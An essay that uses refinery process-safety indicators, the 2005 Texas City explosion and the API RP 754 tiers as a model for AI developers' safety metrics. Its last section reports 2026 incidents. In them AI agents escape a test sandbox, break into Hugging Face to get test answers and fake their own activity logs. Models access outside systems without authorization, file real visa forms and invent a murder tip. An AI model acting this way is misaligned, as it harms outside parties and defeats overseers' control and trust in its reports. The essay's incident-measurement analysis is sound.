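# Leading and lagging process-safety indicators as a model for AI developers' safety metrics

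## Texas City, the Baker Panel and two kinds of safety indicator

Operators of oil refineries and chemical plants use process safety indicators to judge how well they are preventing fires, explosions and mass poisonings. Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened. Leading indicators track the condition of the safeguards, so that managers can act before harm happens. The best-known system for both in the United States is API RP 754, a recommended practice of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association. It sorts events and measures into four tiers. It grew out of a 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, and two investigations' findings about the numbers that BP's managers had trusted. Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now also make safety promises, and outsiders have few numbers by which to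 judge those promises.

### The accident of March 23, 2005

Texas City was BP's largest refinery, with about 1,800 employees. On March 23, 2005, operators were restarting a unit that makes high-octane gasoline components, after a month's shutdown for maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower for more than three hours without letting any out, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The level gauge covered only a short span near the bottom. At 1:04 p.m. the tower held 158 feet of liquid, but the control-room screen showed 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound.

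Liquid then spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe that ran down the side to three relief valves, and the weight of the liquid forced the valves open for six minutes. They discharged into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch such releases, whose stack opened straight to the air. Neither BP nor the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, had ever connected the drum to a flare, which would have burned off the vapor. The drum overfilled, liquid shot out of the stack, and a vapor cloud formed at ground level. The cloud exploded at 1:20 p.m., most likely ignited by an idling diesel pickup truck about 25 feet from the drum.

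The explosion and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contract workers in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum. The blast damaged houses three-quarters of a mile away, 43,000 people had to stay indoors, and losses exceeded $1.5 billion.

### Personal safety and process safety

At the urging of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP set up an independent panel in October 2005 under James Baker, a former U.S. Secretary of State, to examine how the company oversaw safety at its five U.S. refineries. Its members included a retired admiral who had run the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, a union safety specialist and a professor of system safety. The panel studied how BP thought about and managed the risk of an explosion, but had no mandate to find the cause of the Texas City explosion. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent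 Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) bases most of its findings on a distinction between personal and process safety.

Personal safety means preventing injuries to individual workers from everyday hazards such as slips, falls, strains and vehicle accidents. The hazard is usually close to the worker, and the protections are few and simple, such as machine guards, protective clothing or training. Process safety means preventing releases of hazardous material or energy that can cause fires, explosions or mass poisoning. It depends on plant design, inspection, maintenance, alarms and operating procedures, much of which a worker next to the equipment can neither see nor control. One failure can kill many people, including people who live nearby.

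Companies have long had a standard yardstick for personal safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, requires employers to record injuries and illnesses above a certain seriousness, and from those records a company works out its recordable injury rate:

rate = recordable cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 hours are roughly what 100 employees work in a year. A site with 1,800 employees, each working 2,000 hours, logs 3.6 million hours, so 18 recordable cases in a year would give it a rate of 1.0. A leak that hurts nobody adds nothing to the rate, however large it is. OSHA's version leaves out deaths. BP included them but counted each death as one case, the same as a recordable sprain.

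### What BP concluded from its injury rates

In July 2004 the chief executive of BP's refining and marketing business visited Texas City to review its progress, and the refinery's managers reported a "best ever" recordable injury rate. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board contrasted that claim with other events at the site that year. In March a furnace pipe had ruptured and started a fire that did $30 million of damage. In May a contractor had died in a fall. In September hot water and steam burned three workers, two of them fatally. The refinery's process safety manager told colleagues in August that Texas City had $136 million of process safety losses so far that year, over 90 percent of the total for all BP refineries.

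Other figures had been getting worse for longer. BP counted losses of containment, unplanned or uncontrolled releases of material from the tank, pipe or vessel meant to hold it. The counts that Baker and colleagues obtained for Texas City rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004, an increase of 52 percent in two years. Over the same period, the share of process safety fixes that the site completed on time fell from 95 to 79 percent, against a target of 90. The process safety manager observed that the share had been falling since 2003, when the measure stopped counting toward staff bonuses.

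BP's senior managers judged safety at Texas City by the injury rate. The company's vice president for health, safety and environment in refining said executives had considered intervening further there but had not because personal injury rates had improved. On March 17, 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told all plant supervisors that safety performance in the new year "may be the best ever". The site's health and safety plan, dated two days earlier, had warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

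Baker and colleagues concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, and that this gave the company "a false sense of confidence". They found this reliance on injury rates at every level they examined. The refining division's annual safety report for 2005 tracked eight measures, four on injuries or driving and four on the environment. Even in June 2005, after the explosion, BP prepared a paper on its "safety story" that covered deaths, days away from work and recordable injuries but included no process safety measure.

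The panel did not think BP unusual in this. OSHA required companies to record injuries but required no comparable count of leaks, so injury rates were available across the industry. They are a poor guide to major accidents because explosions are so rare that in almost every year they add nothing to the injury figures. The figures therefore measure little besides how well a company manages its routine hazards.

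That argument is stronger than the case evidence behind it. Both investigations worked backward from a disaster at a single company, and neither compared a large sample of refineries to see how often low injury rates and poor process safety occur together. The panel also accepted that most personal and process-safety accidents have the same root cause, faults in the systems a plant uses to prevent them, so one would expect some link between the two records. It explained that a company can run one system well and the other badly, and judged that BP had a relatively effective system for personal safety but had not built an effective one for process safety at any of the five refineries.

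BP knew before the explosion that injury figures could mislead. After three incidents at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, the British safety regulator criticized the company for judging its major hazards by lost-time injuries, and BP agreed that such figures could "provide a false sense of security". In 2003 its safety staff told a committee of the board that they would monitor leaks and overdue inspections across the company, but their report to the same committee a year later contained no information on either. Managers further up the company also received figures that combined several refineries, so a bad trend at one site was hard to see. BP did little with the useful numbers it collected before the explosion, so better indicators would not have been enough on their own.

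### Leading indicators, lagging indicators and barriers

Engineers describe a plant's defenses as barriers, meaning any equipment, procedure or check that stands between a hazard and harm. The high-level alarm on the Texas City tower was a barrier that should have alerted operators to stop pumping. Other barriers were the startup procedure, which called for operators to let liquid out of the tower, and the rule that people not involved in a startup should leave the area. On March 23 all of these failed, along with others. Managers knew before the startup that the level gauge, a sight glass on the tower and a pressure valve were faulty, but went ahead without repairing them.

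A lagging indicator measures harm or failure that has already happened. The standard refinery example is the number of losses of containment in a year. Managers can count such events fairly confidently because they are observable, but they learn of the problem only after a barrier has failed.

A leading indicator measures the condition of safeguards to warn of harm before it happens. Baker and colleagues gave the example of the percentage of equipment past due for inspection, which reflects both the physical state of a plant and how well its managers keep up with their own program. According to BP's figures, 1,191 pressure safety valves at Texas City were past their inspection date in 2002. An overdue valve may still work and a recently tested one may stick, so the panel cautioned that leading indicators are "not absolutely predictive".

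BP's own data support that caution. The total number of overdue inspections BP reported for Texas City fell from 2,105 in 2002 to 1,788 in 2004, while reported leaks rose by half. A manager who watched only the leading indicator would have thought the refinery was improving. Poor data probably explain part of the mismatch, since the early totals have gaps and BP did not track overdue inspections of piping systems there. Refineries also counted overdue inspections differently. Toledo counted each overdue measuring point on a pipe and Carson counted whole piping systems, so their totals were not comparable. BP reported no overdue inspections at Cherry Point for nearly every year, but the panel's consultants found several overdue vessels and numerous overdue piping inspections when they went there.

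Each type of indicator misses some problems, so the British regulator had proposed using them in pairs, an approach it called "dual assurance", and the panel endorsed the idea. For each important safeguard, a company would track both whether people are maintaining it and whether it has failed. If leaks keep rising while inspections are up to date, managers know to check whether the inspections are poor or the leaks have some other cause.

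### Why the line between them blurs

In practice, the same event can fit both definitions. Suppose a corroded pipe drips a few gallons of gasoline, and a crew cleans it up with no fire or injury. For the person in charge of the pipe, the drip is a lagging indicator because the failure has already happened. For someone worried about an explosion, it is an early warning because gasoline outside the pipe can fuel a fire. Baker and colleagues classed loss of containment as a lagging indicator and in the same sentence valued it for what it suggests about future accidents.

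The difficulty goes away once one specifies which harm the indicator is about. A neglected inspection may allow corrosion, which may cause a leak, which may form a vapor cloud, which may explode. Each step lags the steps before it and leads the steps after it. API RP 754 takes roughly this approach, ranking events and conditions in four tiers, with "leading" and "lagging" as rough labels for the two ends of the scale.

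Early steps in the chain are useful for measuring risk because they happen often. A refinery may go decades without a major explosion, so its yearly count of explosions would show no trend. By contrast, Texas City had more than one loss of containment a day in 2004.

But frequency helps only if the small events share causes with the large one, and the Texas City record is mixed on this point. The explosion started when a tower was overfilled during a startup, not with a leaking pipe. The most telling precursor was earlier overfilling of the same tower, which hardly anyone counted. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reviewed five years of computer records and found that in more than three-quarters of earlier startups the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of its gauge, in nearly half of them for over an hour. Operators did not report these episodes, and the refinery's program for recording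 departures from safe limits did not capture them. The blowdown system had also had eight earlier releases. Three of these appeared in no BP database, and BP investigated only two as safety incidents. The rising count of leaks was good evidence that the refinery as a whole was deteriorating. Seeing that this tower was dangerous would have required counting its near misses, which are events that did little or no harm but could have done more under slightly different circumstances.

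### What the investigators recommended

The seventh of the panel's ten recommendations was that BP develop, maintain and periodically update an integrated set of leading and lagging indicators for process safety. Refinery line managers, executives up to the group chief executive, and the board of directors were to monitor the indicators. The panel also asked BP to work with the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, industry, labor organizations and other agencies on a consensus set for the refining and chemical industries. No such set existed in 2007, and the panel was firm that BP should not wait for one.

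By then BP had made a start. In 2006 the board's safety committee began to monitor six measures, three of each type.

| Leading | Lagging |
|---|---|
| Overdue inspections and tests | Uncontrolled releases |
| Completion of major accident risk assessments | Major incidents linked to equipment integrity |
| Closure of recommendations from those assessments | High-potential incidents linked to equipment integrity |

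The panel considered these only a beginning. The operations manager at Texas City had drawn up her own list of indicators in 2005, and she said that she and her staff had to phone or email the supervisors of individual units to get the figures. The panel's report gives the impression that agreeing on indicators was easier than collecting the data for them.

A recommendation from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had a wider effect because it went beyond BP. The Board called on API and the United Steelworkers, which represents many refinery workers, to write a consensus standard for process safety indicators. The standard was to cover leading and lagging measures for public reporting, as well as measures for use inside individual plants. API published RP 754 in response in 2010.

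### Promises by AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models also face harms that could be severe and have few or no precedents, so an observer can learn little from a clean record. Several of them publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which model capabilities the company considers dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and which safeguards it will apply once a model has them. These policies can contain open-ended pledges, which specify no event, number or date by which an observer could find them broken. BP had such a pledge: "no accidents, no harm to people, and no damage to the environment". Baker and colleagues found that the company's management system did not turn such expectations into measurable criteria. A hypothetical AI developer's version might read: "We will not release a model unless its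 safeguards are adequate."

An outsider cannot tell whether a company is keeping a pledge like that, because the company decides what "adequate" means and holds the records of what its models did and how the safeguards performed. People in Texas City could see the explosion at the refinery, but the public may see nothing when a model takes an unauthorized action inside a developer's own network. As long as no harm comes to light, the company appears to have kept its pledge, even if it was only lucky. The panel similarly warned refiners that time without an accident "is not necessarily an indication that all is well". If harm does come to light, the company can still maintain that its safeguards were adequate by the standards of the day. BP's pledge was at least clear enough that an explosion showed BP had broken it. Refiners have since agreed on what to count, from fires and leaks down to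 overdue inspections, under definitions that no single company controls. Could similar indicators settle whether an AI developer has kept its word?

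## How API RP 754 sorts events into four tiers

API RP 754 gives a company a procedure for deciding whether something that went wrong at a plant counts as a process safety event, how serious it was and who should be told. API issued a second edition in 2016 and a third in 2021. The rules and thresholds below are from the third edition, as set out in API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) for companies that submit data. API (2026) announced a fourth edition on August 6, 2026, so anyone classifying an event today should check the numbers against it.

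### The four tiers

Companies record losses of containment in the first two tiers, with the more serious ones in Tier 1. Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems, where a barrier stopped events that were moving toward an accident or an inspection found a barrier in poor condition. Tier 4 covers how well people carry out the routine work that keeps barriers in place.

| Tier | What companies record | Examples | Who receives the figures |
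|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Losses of containment with greater consequences | A fire that kills a worker; a large gas leak | The public, the local community, employees |
| 2 | Losses of containment with lesser consequences | A small fire; a burn that needs medical treatment | The public, the local community, employees |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A relief valve opens; pressure goes above a safe limit | Employees, and the local community if the site chooses |
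| 4 | Operating discipline and management systems | Safety training completed on schedule; emergency drills held | Employees, and the local community if the site chooses |

In a presentation to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, API (2012) explained that outsiders use Tiers 1 and 2 to compare companies, so the standard sets definitions that everyone applies in the same way. Plants range from simple blending to reactions at extreme temperature and pressure, and their barriers differ accordingly. Each company therefore picks its own measures for Tiers 3 and 4, though it must have some at every tier. Each site reports all four tiers to its employees and their representatives once a year, and gives the local community and emergency officials a summary of Tiers 1 and 2.

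According to API's web page on the third edition of *Recommended Practice 754*, Tiers 3 and 4 are for internal use at individual facilities. The figures most likely to give early warning therefore stay inside the facility, and the public learns mostly about barriers that have already failed.

### Whether an event is a loss of primary containment

The first step is to establish that material escaped from a process. API counts production units, storage tanks, boilers, pilot plants and the pipes between them as part of a process. A loss of primary containment is an unplanned or uncontrolled release of any material, including steam, hot water, nitrogen and compressed air, since these can also burn, suffocate or injure people.

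A loss of containment is any "unplanned or uncontrolled" release, so a planned release can still count. The *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), a companion guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, illustrates this with dozens of worked cases. In one, workers replace a faulty relief valve on a live flare line and 350 kg of nitrogen escapes. This is not a loss of containment, because they expected the release and had taken precautions. In another, a steam trap, which discharges hot condensate from time to time by design, goes off as an operator walks by, and the burn to his ankle keeps him off work. This is a Tier 1 event, because nobody planned the timing and the trap discharged next to a common walkway.

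A spill still counts when a dike around the tank catches all of it, because the dike is secondary containment and the tank has already failed to hold the material. A leak from one closed pipe into another closed part of the plant does not count, because nothing reaches the open air.

This definition can leave out serious events. If an explosion inside a vessel does more than $100,000 of damage but nothing escapes, the event belongs in neither Tier 1 nor Tier 2. CCPS advises the company to investigate it as a serious event and consider recording it in Tier 3.

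### What companies leave out

API lists a dozen kinds of event that companies must not report. The ones that matter most are:

- routine emissions that a permit or regulation allows
- personal safety events, such as slips and falls, that did not happen during a release or the response to one
- fires, spills and injuries in offices, workshops and warehouse buildings
- quality-control and research laboratories, though not pilot plants
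- trucks, trains and ships, unless they are connected to the process, are being connected or disconnected, or are serving as storage
- new equipment that has never held process material and is sealed off from the rest of the plant

Without these exclusions, the count would mix different risks. Refineries release gases from their stacks every day, so a count that included permitted emissions would mostly reflect how much each plant produces. Companies do assess emissions that exceed permit limits, which API calls upset emissions. Excluding personal safety events keeps the count from turning back into an injury rate. If an operator slips on an oily floor and misses work, that is a personal injury. If he slips while responding to a small leak of flammable liquid, it is a Tier 1 event, but if he slips during the cleanup several hours later, it is a personal injury again.

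The transport rule also determines which company is responsible for an event. Suppose two railcars of chlorine arrive at a plant, and the second leaks six pounds while waiting to unload. If the receiving tank has room for both cars, the second is still in transit and the leak is outside the standard. If the tank lacks room, the car is serving as storage and the plant has a Tier 2 event. The leak is equally dangerous either way, but a fixed rule is useful because a company deciding after each leak would have an obvious reason to say the railcar wasn't part of its process.

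API's guide does not explain why it excludes laboratories, but the reason may be that they handle small quantities in equipment quite unlike a refinery's. The exclusion covers only events that start in a laboratory. If fumes from the refinery's sewer drift into a laboratory and catch fire, causing $5,000 of damage, the company records a Tier 2 event.

Exclusions can also remove deaths from the process safety count. In an example from CCPS, a contractor bypasses the safety controls on a reactor that workers have deliberately filled with nitrogen, climbs in and dies. Because the company planned and controlled the nitrogen release, it records a personal safety death but no process safety event. A site therefore needs an injury log as well as the tiers.

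### What puts an event in Tier 1 or Tier 2

When a company has a loss of containment that no exclusion covers, it checks the consequences against the Tier 1 column. A single match puts the event in Tier 1. If nothing matches, the company checks the Tier 2 column.

| Consequence | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to an employee or contractor | Death, or an injury that keeps the person off work on a later day | Any other recordable injury |
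| Injury to a third party, such as a visitor or resident | Death or hospital admission | None |
| Effect on the community | Official evacuation or order to stay indoors | None |
| Fire or explosion | Direct cost of $100,000 or more | Direct cost of $2,500 or more |
| Unignited release | Tier 1 quantity within any one hour | Tier 2 quantity within any one hour |
| Discharge from a relief device, or upset emission | Tier 1 quantity within any one hour, plus a further effect | Tier 2 quantity within any one hour, plus a further effect |

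A company records an event once, even if it has several consequences. A spill that ignites, kills one worker and injures three others counts as a single Tier 1 event.

Hospital admission means that the hospital formally accepts the patient into a ward for overnight care. A neighbor's injury does not trigger Tier 1 if doctors treat it in the emergency room and send the neighbor home, and Tier 2 has no criterion for third parties.

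Direct cost covers repairs, like-for-like replacement and cleanup. It excludes lost production, fines, inspections to assess the damage, and upgrades. In one of CCPS's cases, a company spends $160,000 after a fire: $15,000 on inspection, $95,000 on upgraded pipes and $50,000 on making an abandoned vessel safe. Like-for-like pipes would have cost $45,000, so the direct cost is $95,000 and the fire falls just short of Tier 1. Until 2016 the Tier 1 threshold was $25,000. Kelly Keim, vice-chair of the drafting committee, wrote in Chemical Processing's *Process Safety* (2017) that the committee raised it to bring Tier 1 fires closer in significance to other Tier 1 events.

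Relief devices get a row of their own because opening is what they are for. When pressure in a vessel climbs too high, a relief valve lets material out so that the vessel does not burst. Recording every discharge in Tier 1 or Tier 2 would penalize a barrier for working. A discharge counts there only if it exceeds the threshold quantity and also does one of four further things:

- sends liquid falling to the ground, which engineers call rainout
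- reaches a place where it could endanger people
- forces people on the site to evacuate or take shelter
- leads officials to protect the public, for instance by closing a road

If a relief valve vents 300 pounds of propane that disperses harmlessly, the event is neither Tier 1 nor Tier 2, although the quantity exceeds the Tier 2 threshold. At Texas City, liquid shot out of the top of the blowdown stack, so a large enough discharge would have been a Tier 1 event even without a fire.

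Companies do not count purely precautionary evacuations of their own workers, but they must count precautionary measures for the public. The exclusion lets a plant manager clear the site early without adding to the count. Public officials largely decide whether neighbors need protection, and the company cannot disregard their decision afterward.

### How the quantities follow the hazard

A kilogram of chlorine is far more dangerous than a kilogram of diesel, so API sorts materials into eight categories and sets lower thresholds for the more hazardous ones. The thresholds for outdoor releases within one hour are as follows.

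| Category | Typical materials | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases most deadly to inhale | 5 kg | 0.5 kg |
| 2 | Chlorine, hydrogen sulfide | 25 kg | 2.5 kg |
| 3 | Hydrogen chloride gas | 100 kg | 10 kg |
| 4 | Gases harmful to inhale | 200 kg | 20 kg |
| 5 | Flammable gases such as propane | 500 kg | 50 kg |
| 6 | Gasoline, benzene, lighter crude oil | 1,000 kg | 100 kg |
| 7 | Diesel, heavier crude oil, nitrogen | 2,000 kg | 200 kg |
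| 8 | Strong acids, less flammable oils | None | 1,000 kg |

The outdoor Tier 2 threshold is a tenth of the outdoor Tier 1 threshold wherever both exist. Indoor Tier 1 thresholds are a tenth of the outdoor Tier 1 figures, and indoor Tier 2 thresholds are half of the outdoor Tier 2 figures. Keim explained that the committee cut the indoor Tier 1 thresholds in 2016, from half of the outdoor amount, after gas dispersion modeling showed that the smaller quantity could do similar harm inside a building, even a well-ventilated one.

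For mixtures that the hazard classifications do not already cover, CCPS gives a shortcut, which is to calculate what percentage of its own threshold each component reached and add the percentages. Suppose a pipe releases 4,000 pounds of liquid that is 30 percent formaldehyde, 45 percent methanol and the rest water. The 1,200 pounds of formaldehyde is 27.3 percent of its 4,400-pound threshold, and the 1,800 pounds of methanol is 81.8 percent of its 2,200-pound threshold. The total is 109.1 percent, so the release is a Tier 1 event even though neither chemical reached its own threshold.

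The one-hour limit confines the count to sudden releases. If ten barrels of gasoline leak steadily over two weeks, the event is in neither Tier 1 nor Tier 2. If the same ten barrels leak steadily over an hour and a half, at most 6.7 barrels escape in any one hour, just under the Tier 1 threshold of seven, so the event is in Tier 2. CCPS also describes an open valve that vents a million pounds of natural gas over six months. At about 100 kg an hour, this is only a Tier 2 event, although it may well concern environmental regulators.

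The committee kept to acute dangers such as fire. It considered adding long-term dangers such as cancer, but the international hazard classes for these do not grade how potent a chemical is. Ethanol would have counted the same as a substance that some studies rate about 100 million times as potent a carcinogen.

Companies still have some choice in how they apply the Tier 1 and Tier 2 definitions, although API told the Chemical Safety Board that companies could apply them "unambiguously". Suppose an operator finds ten barrels of spilled benzene that were not there two hours earlier, on the previous round. The event is in Tier 1 if the company assumes that it all leaked within an hour, but in Tier 2 if it assumes that the leak began just after the last round, which gives a rate of five barrels an hour. CCPS accepts either assumption as long as the company always uses the same one. Companies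 may likewise classify a material by its safety data sheet or by a laboratory test. Consistency keeps a company's figures comparable from year to year, but two companies could still place identical spills in different tiers.

### When the release catches fire

If the material ignites, the company disregards the quantity released and classifies the event by the harm and the cost of the damage. CCPS reasons that the damage done by a burned release represents its full potential for harm. In one of its cases, 800 kg of flammable gas escapes from a pipe, burns in a jet of flame and does $3,500 of damage. The quantity is well over the Tier 1 threshold, but the event is in Tier 2. If a furnace tube leaks 13,000 pounds of gas that burns inside the furnace and does only $2,000 of damage, the event is in neither Tier 1 nor Tier 2.

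This reasoning is open to question, because the damage from one fire may not show how dangerous the leak was. A jet of flame that points at the sky does little damage, but the same jet pointing at a neighboring vessel could destroy a unit. Classifying fires by the quantity released would have captured some of that danger. Classifying them by damage has the advantage that a company can establish the cost after the event. It also follows a general principle of Tiers 1 and 2, that of classifying what happened, not what might have happened.

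### Three releases of flammable gas

Suppose three pipes at a refinery leak propane outdoors, each for less than an hour. None of the gas ignites, nobody is hurt, and no one outside the plant has to do anything.

- The first leak is 600 kg. This is above 500 kg, so it is a Tier 1 event.
- The second is 60 kg. This is below 500 kg but above 50 kg, so it is a Tier 2 event.
- The third is 10 kg. It is in neither tier, but the site can record it in Tier 3 as a smaller loss of containment.

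Small changes in the facts would change these classifications. Indoors, the 60 kg leak would be a Tier 1 event because the indoor Tier 1 threshold is 50 kg, but the 10 kg leak would still be below the indoor Tier 2 threshold of 25 kg. If the 60 kg had leaked outdoors evenly over two hours, only 30 kg would have escaped in any one hour, and the event would not have reached Tier 2. If the 10 kg leak had ignited and burned a worker too badly for her to work the next day, it would have been a Tier 1 event.

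### Tiers 3 and 4

A site needs a third tier for events like the 10 kg leak, which did no harm but involved a pipe failure that could cause a larger leak next time. API suggests four kinds of Tier 3 event: going beyond a safe operating limit, inspection results outside the acceptable range, demands on safety systems such as relief valves, and losses of containment too small for Tier 2. CCPS's examples include a snow plow that grazes a gas line, a safety disk installed with its shipping cover still on, and an emergency vent pipe found completely blocked with rust. CCPS advises companies to consider what such an event could have caused, as well as what it did cause, when deciding how thoroughly to investigate it.

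The earlier startups at Texas City, when liquid rose past the top of the tower's gauge, would have fit Tier 3 well. But the refinery would have counted them only if it had set a limit for the level and someone had recorded each time the liquid passed it.

For Tier 4, API suggests measures such as whether staff close safety action items, finish training on schedule, complete checks on safety-critical equipment and hold emergency drills. These measures can change without an accident or near miss. The boundary between Tiers 3 and 4 is loose, and CCPS notes that it depends on how a company defines near misses. API's presenter did not see this as a problem. He quoted the safety researcher Andrew Hopkins, who argued that an indicator should measure whether the controls work, and that calling it lead or lag is "ultimately of little consequence".

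### Severity weighting

Tier 1 has a minimum severity but no maximum, so a 600 kg propane leak that harms nobody and an explosion that kills fifteen people each count as one event. To distinguish them, companies score every Tier 1 event in five categories and add up the points.

| Points | Human health | Direct cost of fire or explosion | Release, as a multiple of the Tier 1 threshold | Community | Off-site environment |
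|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recordable injury to a worker | $100,000 to $1 million | 1 to 3 | Order to stay indoors, road closure or evacuation under 3 hours | Cleanup of $100,000 to $1 million |
| 3 | Worker off work, or third party needing more than first aid | $1 million to $10 million | 3 to 9 | Order to stay indoors or road closure over 3 hours, or evacuation of 3 to 24 hours | $1 million to $10 million, or small-scale harm to wildlife |
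| 9 | One worker killed, or one third party in hospital | $10 million to $100 million | 9 to 27 | Evacuation of 24 to 48 hours | $10 million to $100 million, or medium-scale harm to wildlife |
| 27 | Several workers killed, several third parties in hospital, or one third party killed | $100 million or more | 27 or more | Evacuation over 48 hours | $100 million or more, or large-scale harm to wildlife |

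The 600 kg leak is 1.2 times its threshold, so it gets 1 point. If a worker had also broken an arm while escaping and missed a week of work, the event would get 3 more points, for a total of 4. The drafting committee decided in 2016 not to make the weighting mandatory, but API has required it since the 2021 edition.

CCPS gives the range of scores as 1 to 135, where 135 means 27 points in each of five categories. That maximum looks out of reach, because companies do not score the quantity released when there is a fire or explosion. An event that gets points for fire damage therefore gets none for material, so the practical maximum is 27 points in each of four categories, or 108. The minimum may be 0 rather than 1. The material column counts only what gets past secondary containment, so a large spill that a dike holds completely, with no vapor escaping, is a Tier 1 event that seems to get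 no points.

A worker's death and a $10 million fire each add 9 to the total, although API says it does not mean to equate them and that an event with a higher score is not necessarily "worse". The scores are also capped, so two deaths score the same as fifteen, and $100 million of damage scores the same as $1 billion. A company can use the weights to separate minor Tier 1 events from serious ones, but they are of little use for comparing two disasters.

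### Scoring Texas City

The standard did not exist in 2005, so any tier assigned to the Texas City explosion is retrospective, but the deaths alone would make it a Tier 1 event.

| Category | Facts | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Human health | 15 contract workers killed | 27 |
| Direct cost | Losses of more than $1.5 billion | Probably 27 |
| Material released | Not scored, because the vapor exploded | 0 |
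| Community | 43,000 people had to stay indoors | 1 or 3 |
| Off-site environment | Depends on cleanup costs and harm to wildlife | Not scored here |

The direct cost is uncertain because a company's total losses can include lost production and fines, which API leaves out. But repairs and cleanup would have passed $100 million if they made up only about a fifteenth of the $1.5 billion. The community score depends on whether people stayed indoors for more than three hours, regardless of how many did. With a direct cost above $100 million, the explosion scores 55 or 57 points before any for the environment. With a direct cost between $10 million and $100 million, it scores 37 or 39. The 180 injuries add no points because the deaths already earn the maximum for human health.

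By the same method, the furnace pipe that ruptured at the refinery in March 2004 and started a $30 million fire would have been a Tier 1 event, with 9 points if the $30 million was all direct cost. The release of hot water and steam that killed two workers in September would also have been Tier 1, with 27 points for the deaths. Hot water counts even though it has no threshold quantity. The contractor who died in a fall in May would not have been counted in Tier 1 or Tier 2 unless he fell while responding to a release or escaping from one. Texas City would therefore have reported at least two Tier 1 events for the year in which its managers announced a "best ever" injury rate.

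## Deciding which AI events to count

Workers at a refinery can see a loss of containment because the material is outside the pipe. API's first two tiers depend on such events being easy to observe. An AI developer that wants a similar system needs an event that is about as easy to identify and that usually happens before anyone is seriously harmed, but the AI industry has not agreed on one.

The choice of which events to count already affects the figures. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October 2026 in which AI agents took unauthorized actions during training or testing. (An agent is a model that acts on its own, for instance by browsing websites or running programs.) The article is by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, whose own tally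 from company reports and other documents is over 80. Nobody can tell which number is right without a rule for what counts as a case.

### Cases from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The tests ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to have no internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that agents built on two models got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Apparently nobody had instructed them to do so. According to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. The nonprofit METR later investigated and, according to the San Francisco news site Mission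 Local, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board, about 700 of them had joined the attack, and agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

TechRadar's list of outside parties affected by such incidents also includes the Medicare portal of Services Australia, which administers the country's public health insurance. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after that breach.

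After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records, reviewing more than 141,000 test runs according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three occasions on which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems. TechRadar attributes the live connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner. The models' instructions described the exercise as an offline simulation.

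In October Anthropic disclosed some less serious cases. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a U.S. government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. The department received 20 incomplete visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August, and processed none of them. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* places all the submissions in 2026, while PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) places the August ones in 2025. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. A White House task force called the incidents unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems.

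PJ Media also covers a case in Philadelphia. During a test on July 18, a Claude model came across a website that collects tips about an unsolved murder, made up a sighting near the crime scene and submitted it. The website's spam filter caught the tip before detectives saw it. Anthropic found the submission on September 28 and told the police on October 7.

### Choosing the basic event

Loss of containment is a suitable basic event for refineries to count because staff can tell that it has happened without knowing what anyone intended, and because it shows that one of the company's own barriers has failed. It is also far more common than explosions, some of which begin with a loss of containment. Candidates for an AI equivalent can be judged by the same criteria.

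Theft of a model's weights looks most like a leak, because something leaves the place that was meant to hold it. The weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But a developer might go many years without a theft, and a count of thefts would then be as uninformative as a refinery's count of explosions. A thief also leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. A company should count theft as a serious event, but theft cannot be its main measure.

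It is harder to establish that a bypassed safeguard enabled serious misuse. If a user got around the filters meant to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon, staff would have to find out what the user did next and whether the user could have done it without the model. Developers often cannot see that much. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that they see least with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer could count every bypass instead, but the total would partly reflect how many people were trying.

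*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". This definition is reasonable for emergency planning but weak as a unit for counting, because staff would have to judge each time whether the consequences could have been catastrophic.

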